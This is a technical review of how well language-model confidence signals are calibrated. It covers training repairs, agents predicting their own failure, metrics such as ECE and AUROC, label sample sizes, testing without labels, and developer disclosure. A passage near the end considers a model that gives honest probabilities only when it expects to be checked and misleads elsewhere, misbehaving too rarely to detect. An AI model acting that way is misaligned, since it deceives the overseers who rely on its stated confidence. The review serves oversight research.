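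On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO lowered the ECE of verbalized confidence from 0.435 to 0.128, while GRPO lowered it to 0.372. DCPO raised accuracy by 11.8 points, about as much as GRPO did, and its final accuracy was 4.3 points higher than RLCR's.

### Predicting failure on long tasks

Agents need a different kind of confidence, because a step can be reasonable even when the task will fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave an estimated probability with every action that the whole attempt would succeed. A Brier reward then scored each of these probabilities against the attempt's final outcome.

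In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, four versions of the reward cut the ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 without reducing task success. Much of this drop came from the agents learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054.

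The first three steps of each attempt give better evidence that the agent learned more than this. AUROC on these steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. The agent got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling successful attempts from failed ones on the same task. An overseer could therefore use the signal at the start to decide which tasks to give to a person, but not to decide when to interrupt a particular attempt.

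Hathidara then trained the agent again in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where it did get better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, but only in the first few steps. This shows that the training method can work in a second environment, but not that confidence learned in one environment carries over to another. Hathidara also did only one training run for each version of the ALFWorld reward.

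### Whether a repair reaches other signals and tasks

The same study gives the clearest evidence that stated confidence can improve while token probabilities get worse. In experiments on recorded attempts, low token entropy (high certainty about each next token) predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did before training, but worse afterward.

| AUROC after training | Stated confidence | Token certainty |
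|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 0.722 | 0.399 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.850 | 0.430 |

The values below 0.5 mean that the agent was more certain of its tokens on steps from failed attempts than on steps from successful ones. Training also rewarded the agent for reproducing the recorded actions, which could have sharpened its token probabilities, so the confidence reward may not be the cause. Part of the stated confidence's high AUROC comes from the agent's position in the attempt. A predictor using only step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.855 on TextWorld and 0.799 on WebShop.

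Guo, Gu and colleagues found a reason to expect this kind of separation. They compared the model's token probabilities before and after training and found that the changes were concentrated where it writes its confidence. The model's internal states already contained some information about whether its answer was right, and training mostly taught it to express that information in the number. There is therefore little reason to expect the model's logit margins to have improved. Xiao and colleagues restored the calibration of the probabilities assigned to answer letters, but that is weak evidence about the percentages the same model would write.

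Evidence that calibration repairs carry over to new tasks is limited. The best comes from RLCR's results on the six datasets it wasn't trained on. Xie and colleagues tested their repair on the seven tasks used to train it, and Tan and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset. RLCR was tested on question-answering and mathematics benchmarks with known answers, so the results don't show whether the model's stated confidence would stay calibrated on questions its supervisors can't answer.

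## Tests of whether a confidence signal is still usable

Fixing one confidence signal may not fix others, and the fix may not carry over to new tasks. Developers who rely on confidence therefore need to test the exact signal their method uses, on cases like those where they will use it.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the signal. Write down the model checkpoint, the prompt, the answer format, the order of the options, the sampling settings and the formula that turns the output into a score.
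2. Run the model on unlabelled cases from the intended use, then label a random sample of them.
3. Use one part of the sample to set any threshold or temperature, and keep the rest for testing.
4. Choose a pass mark before seeing the results.
5. Repeat the test after every post-training stage and every change of model, prompt or type of case.

A model's expressed confidence can depend heavily on the format used to ask for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, so a question with high confidence in one format often had low confidence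 in another. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. They passed on 26.8% of those questions, although under that scoring passing makes sense only if the chance of being right is below two thirds.

Li and colleagues found smaller differences of the same kind in the commercial judge JEV. JEV can return a probability for each label or the probability that a statement is true, and on the same 48 examples the two differed by 0.055 on average, enough to move some cases across a threshold. Seven of JEV's 350 JudgeBench verdicts also changed between two rounds of data collection, so a hosted model needs occasional retesting even if the user changes nothing.

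The labels need checking too. Ghosh and colleagues had people review 200 automatically graded answers and found five mistakes. In each case, the grader had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting. Such mistakes make a model look more overconfident than it is.

The separate test set in step 3 shows whether a correction works beyond the cases used to fit it. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature to JEV's scores on each of three benchmarks. On new cases, this lowered log loss on HaluEval from 0.496 to 0.304 but raised it on JudgeBench and RewardBench. A developer who keeps adjusting a method against the same test set also needs a new test set, because repeated adjustment can inflate the results, as unlimited submissions probably did to the automated researchers' PGR.

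Nakkiran and colleagues say calibration may depend on the questions, the post-training, the examples in the prompt and whether the model reasons first, so retesting matters when any of these changes. In the Tülu 3 models, high-confidence errors increased at each of the three post-training stages, so a good result at one stage would have been weak evidence of a good result at the next.

### Matching the test to the use

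The tests marked "proposal" below follow from how the methods work. They still need trials to show that a good result predicts good training.

| Use of confidence | Test | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | How often the student is on the right side of the threshold when the teacher is wrong | Proposal |
| Unsupervised labels | Scores on questions that have no answer | Canavan and colleagues |
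| Logit margins | Change in the margin when the two options swap places | Li and colleagues for verdicts and confidence; proposal for margins |
| Soft labels and Bayes' rule | Gap between probability and accuracy at the levels the method uses | Standard reliability diagram |
| Majority vote as the reward | Accuracy of the majority answer before training | Proposal |
| Passing uncertain cases to a reviewer | Upper bound on the error rate above the threshold | Jung and colleagues |

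With the confidence loss, the student's own prediction outweighs the weak label once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, so the developer should test the student at that point in training. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 300 of 1,000 labelled examples. If the student's thresholded prediction is right on 200 of those 300 and wrong on 50 of the other 700, following the student corrects 200 labels and introduces 50 errors. A student that had merely copied its teacher would be wrong on all 300, and the loss would then reinforce the teacher's mistakes.

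**Unsupervised labels.** Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions, and some probes simply learned to tell the two subjects apart. A developer could avoid this by using unanswerable questions that resemble the answerable ones, such as word problems with a necessary number removed. A usable method would score these problems near the middle of the range.

One test swaps the order of two replies and compares the judge's logit margins. If the margin in favour of reply A is 3.0 when A comes first and −1.0 when it comes second, the average is 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 for A, and position shifts the margin by 2.0 in each direction. The first order alone would give a probability of 0.95. Averaging both orders helps some judges much more than others. In Li and colleagues' tests, it raised the AUROC of Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence from 0.817 to 0.905 but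 left JEV's almost unchanged (0.863 and 0.858). The test needs no labels, but a model that prefers the wrong reply in both orders passes it.

In a **majority vote** test, the developer samples several answers to each question from the untrained model and measures how often the most common answer is right. That share is the highest accuracy that sharpening alone can reach. If it is 70% on 300 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The Model Collapse Step is a less direct measure and requires a training run.

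### Why one ECE value is not enough

A low ECE can come from scores that say little about individual answers. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. They used a standard decomposition of the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\text{reliability}}_{\text{gap between confidence and accuracy}} - \underbrace{\text{resolution}}_{\text{spread of accuracy across bins}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{fixed by overall accuracy } \bar a}$$

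Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so lower is better. Resolution is high when the accuracy in each bin is far from the overall accuracy.

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
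| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalized confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. After calibration, it stayed close to the overall accuracy and rarely exceeded 0.5, so it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Agreement among samples had about twice the resolution, which made it more useful for choosing answers to check. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a model with high accuracy can also get a deceptively low ECE by giving every answer high confidence.

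ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.51 and is right on all of them, and gives the other half 0.49 and is wrong on all of them. With a bin edge at 0.50, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 0.49 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.49. With a single bin from 0.45 to 0.55, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.50, so the ECE is 0. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that no estimator, binned or not, can reliably recover the squared version of ECE from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

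Binning usually has a milder effect on real models. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because most of its stated confidences were a few round numbers such as 95 and 100. A developer can give each stated value its own bin for a model like that. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) found that ordinary ECE closely tracked a smoothed version on image classifiers. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 was much worse calibrated in other languages than in English at every number of bins tested. Binning therefore seems unlikely to reverse a large difference between models, but it can change whether a model passes a strict limit.

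Averaging across groups probably hides more miscalibration than binning does. If a model gives 0.8 to science answers that are right 95% of the time and to an equal number of law answers that are right 65% of the time, the errors cancel and the ECE is 0. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that models for identifying clinical conditions had much larger calibration errors on positive cases than on negative ones, however the predictions were binned. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models across patient groups, reports a mean ECE of 0.069 and a mean worst-bin error of 0.341. Chance may explain part of that difference, since the worst bin often contains few patients. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can also vary between groups. The AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.57 on pairs that tested formatting instructions and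 between 0.69 and 0.81 on four other kinds of question.

Rare high-confidence errors hardly affect the expected calibration error (ECE), because it is an average. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 answers have a confidence of 0.999 and the rest are perfectly calibrated. If 90 of the 9,000 are wrong, there are ten times as many errors as the confidence implies, but the ECE is only 0.008. That is about the same as GPT-4's ECE before post-training, which OpenAI presented as an example of good calibration.

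### SmoothECE, Brier score, AUROC and risk–coverage curves

SmoothECE removes the dependence on bins. As Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) explain in *Smooth ECE*, it smooths the observations before computing the calibration error. For answers with confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t - c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt,$$

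where $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, adjusted near 0 and 1. Each answer's error thus spreads over nearby confidence levels, where it can cancel errors in the other direction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes how the method sets the width: it searches for the value at which $\sigma$ equals the resulting SmoothECE, so the user has nothing to choose. In the example with confidences of 0.51 and 0.49, SmoothECE is about 0.06 wherever anyone would have put the bin edges.

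SmoothECE is still an average, so it shares ECE's other weaknesses. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that SmoothECE's diagrams don't show how well the scores separate cases, which made two recalibration methods hard to compare.

| Measure | Responds to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ECE and SmoothECE | Level of the scores | Poor ranking, rare confident errors, groups whose errors cancel |
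| Brier score | Level and ranking together | Rare confident errors; differences in difficulty between tasks |
| AUROC | Ranking over all pairs of answers | Inflated scores, errors at the very top |
| Risk–coverage curve | Error rate at each level of coverage | Movement of a fixed threshold along the curve |

The Brier score is a poor way to compare tasks of different difficulty. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's answers in Chinese had the worst ECE of any language, 0.419, but nearly the best Brier score among the non-English languages, 0.196. These answers were mostly wrong and had fairly low confidence. A model that is always wrong with a confidence of 0.42 has a Brier score of 0.18, while one that is right half the time and always gives a confidence of 0.50 has a score of 0.25.

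AUROC gives the same weight to every pair of right and wrong answers, but escalation depends on the answers with the highest scores. For example, suppose two signals each score the same 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The first puts five wrong answers above every right answer and the other 95 below them all. The second puts all 100 wrong answers above 5% of the right answers and below the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. A developer who accepts the top 100 answers would accept five errors with the first signal and none with the second.

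A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers against coverage, the share of answers accepted, as the confidence threshold falls. For the ten invented answers in the opening section, the error rate is 0% at 20% coverage, 25% at 40% and 40% at full coverage. If post-training inflates the scores without changing their order or the answers, the curve stays the same, but a fixed threshold accepts more answers and so sits at a higher-coverage point on the curve. Developers should therefore mark the threshold in use on the curve and compare its position before and after an update.

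### How many labels a test needs

Good results on a small sample can't rule out rare errors. If $n$ randomly chosen accepted cases contain no errors, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the $R$ that solves

$$(1-R)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 cases, the bound is about 1%. The table gives the number of accepted cases needed for several bounds, including when the sample contains a few errors.

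| Errors found | Error rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | about 7,750 |

A test that allows no errors often rejects a good signal. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the chance that 299 cases contain no errors is only 22%. With 773 cases and up to three errors allowed, the same signal passes 46% of the time. The developer must choose the sample size in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the bound.

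Only accepted cases count toward these numbers. If the threshold accepts 40% of cases, a random sample of 750 contains about 300 of them. Running the model needs no labels, so it takes less labeling to run it first and then label 300 cases drawn at random from those above the threshold. The cases also need to be independent, so ten answers to the same question provide less evidence than answers to ten different questions.

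The precision of a ranking estimate depends mainly on how many wrong answers the sample contains. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 300 answers, 30 of them wrong, has a margin of error of about ±0.07.

Small samples also limit how complicated a correction can be. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) combines the verdicts of up to seven language-model judges into one calibrated prediction. A simple method gives each judge a weight, while a more flexible one makes a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts. If each of seven judges can choose A, B or a tie, there are 2,187 combinations, and most would never appear in a few hundred labelled cases.

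The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons across four datasets, with 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The difference was statistically clear in 11 of them and often small. On artificial data in which the right answer depended on a particular combination of six verdicts, the table's squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels grew and the labelled data came to include every combination. Zhu and colleagues suggest using about a quarter of the labels to propose panels of judges, half to fit them and a quarter to choose between them. Their fitting totals exclude the labels for proposing and choosing panels, so the total number of labels needed was higher. The study concerns panels, but the same reasoning supports fitting a single threshold or temperature when labels are scarce.

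The rule for choosing a threshold matters as much as the number of labels. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew small labelled sets and looked for the cheapest threshold that kept a cascade from JEV to GPT-6 within two points of GPT-6's accuracy. When they applied this limit to the observed loss in accuracy, the chosen threshold missed the target on the remaining cases in 40% to 50% of draws, however many labels they used. Applying it to a pessimistic estimate of the loss cut the failures to about 5% with 96 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each of the two benchmarks cut them to 0.6%. All the draws came from one pool of cases, so the failure rates would probably be higher on new kinds of case.

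### Testing where labels are missing

These calculations all assume that someone can label the sample correctly, but scalable oversight is meant for questions where people can't. Three substitutes are available, but none fully solves the problem.

**Easier questions.** A developer can test the signal on questions with known answers, group them by difficulty, and assume the trend continues on harder ones. The trend may not continue. Lang and colleagues' P(IK) score worked well on school science but was slightly worse than chance on GSM8K. Easy cases can also hide a weakness. JEV and GPT-6 scored 99.8% and 99.7% on the 3,286 items that all 13 other language-model judges got right, but JEV trailed GPT-6 by 15 points on items that six to nine of those judges got wrong. If overconfidence grows with difficulty on questions people can check, that is a good reason not to trust the signal on harder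 ones, but if it doesn't grow, that is only weak evidence that the signal is safe there.

**Delayed outcomes.** Some answers can be checked later, for example when a forecast resolves, a program fails in use or another laboratory repeats an experiment. The developer records the model's confidence when it answers and later compares it with the outcome. But the developer may have replaced the model before enough outcomes arrive. The answers that resolve may also be unrepresentative, because quick and visible failures are discovered first. If people act on a warning and prevent the failure, the developer can't tell from the outcome whether the warning was right.

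**Expert labels.** Specialists can spend hours on a few hundred cases that ordinary reviewers would have to judge in minutes. At half an hour each, the 3,000 cases needed to bound the error rate at 0.1% would take 1,500 hours. The experts' own mistakes also limit the test. If the model is wrong on 0.1% of accepted cases and the experts mislabel 1%, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 33 apparent errors, only three of them real. Experts may also be unable to decide. A member of Li and colleagues' team reviewed 69 JudgeBench items on which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed and left 11 unresolved.

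Developers can swap the options and ask unanswerable questions even on the hardest topics, because neither test requires them to know the correct answers. These tests can reveal a bad signal but can't confirm a good one, since a model with a consistent false belief would pass both. Canavan and colleagues likewise warn that a method could do well on their datasets and still fail on real tasks because of unforeseen difficulties.

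A model that behaves differently when its input suggests that no one will check its answer could pass every test described here. It might give honest probabilities on questions that look like a benchmark and misleading ones elsewhere. Choosing cases at random from real use, after the model has answered, removes many of the clues, because the cases to check haven't been chosen when it answers. However, the model may still recognize questions that nobody could check. It could also misbehave so rarely that a sample of 3,000 cases would probably miss it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly note that standard calibration measures don't detect actions that an agent takes with very low probability. Canavan and colleagues state that their tests don't address AI systems that deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit their knowledge.

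### What developers disclose

Developers could publish many of these measurements when they release a model. In a September 2026 paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that this would take little extra work, because the calculation needs only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer. Most multiple-choice, mathematics and coding benchmarks already provide the judgment. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a methodological gap. Calibration is harder to measure for open-ended writing, since neither the confidence nor the correctness of a long response has an agreed definition.

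The researchers found no calibration results in nine model reports, which covered GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They describe the review as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases, and it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra. Their main example of disclosure remains OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4.

In an outside evaluation, Li and colleagues measured how well the probabilities that GPT-6 Astra writes out separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones, and found AUROCs of 0.894 on RewardBench, 0.907 on JudgeBench and 0.831 on HaluEval. The results cover only judging tasks, with one prompt and low reasoning effort, so they don't show how reliable the model's confidence is in other work. Outsiders also can't compare the released model with its earlier training stages. JEV, a product built around confidence, returns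 a separate confidence value alongside its label probabilities, but TypeSafe AI doesn't publish the formula for it.

A single calibration column would have the same weaknesses as any single expected calibration error (ECE) value. A more useful disclosure would include the signal and prompt used, along with the number of answers and errors above several confidence thresholds for each kind of task. It would give these counts for the base model and each post-training stage.
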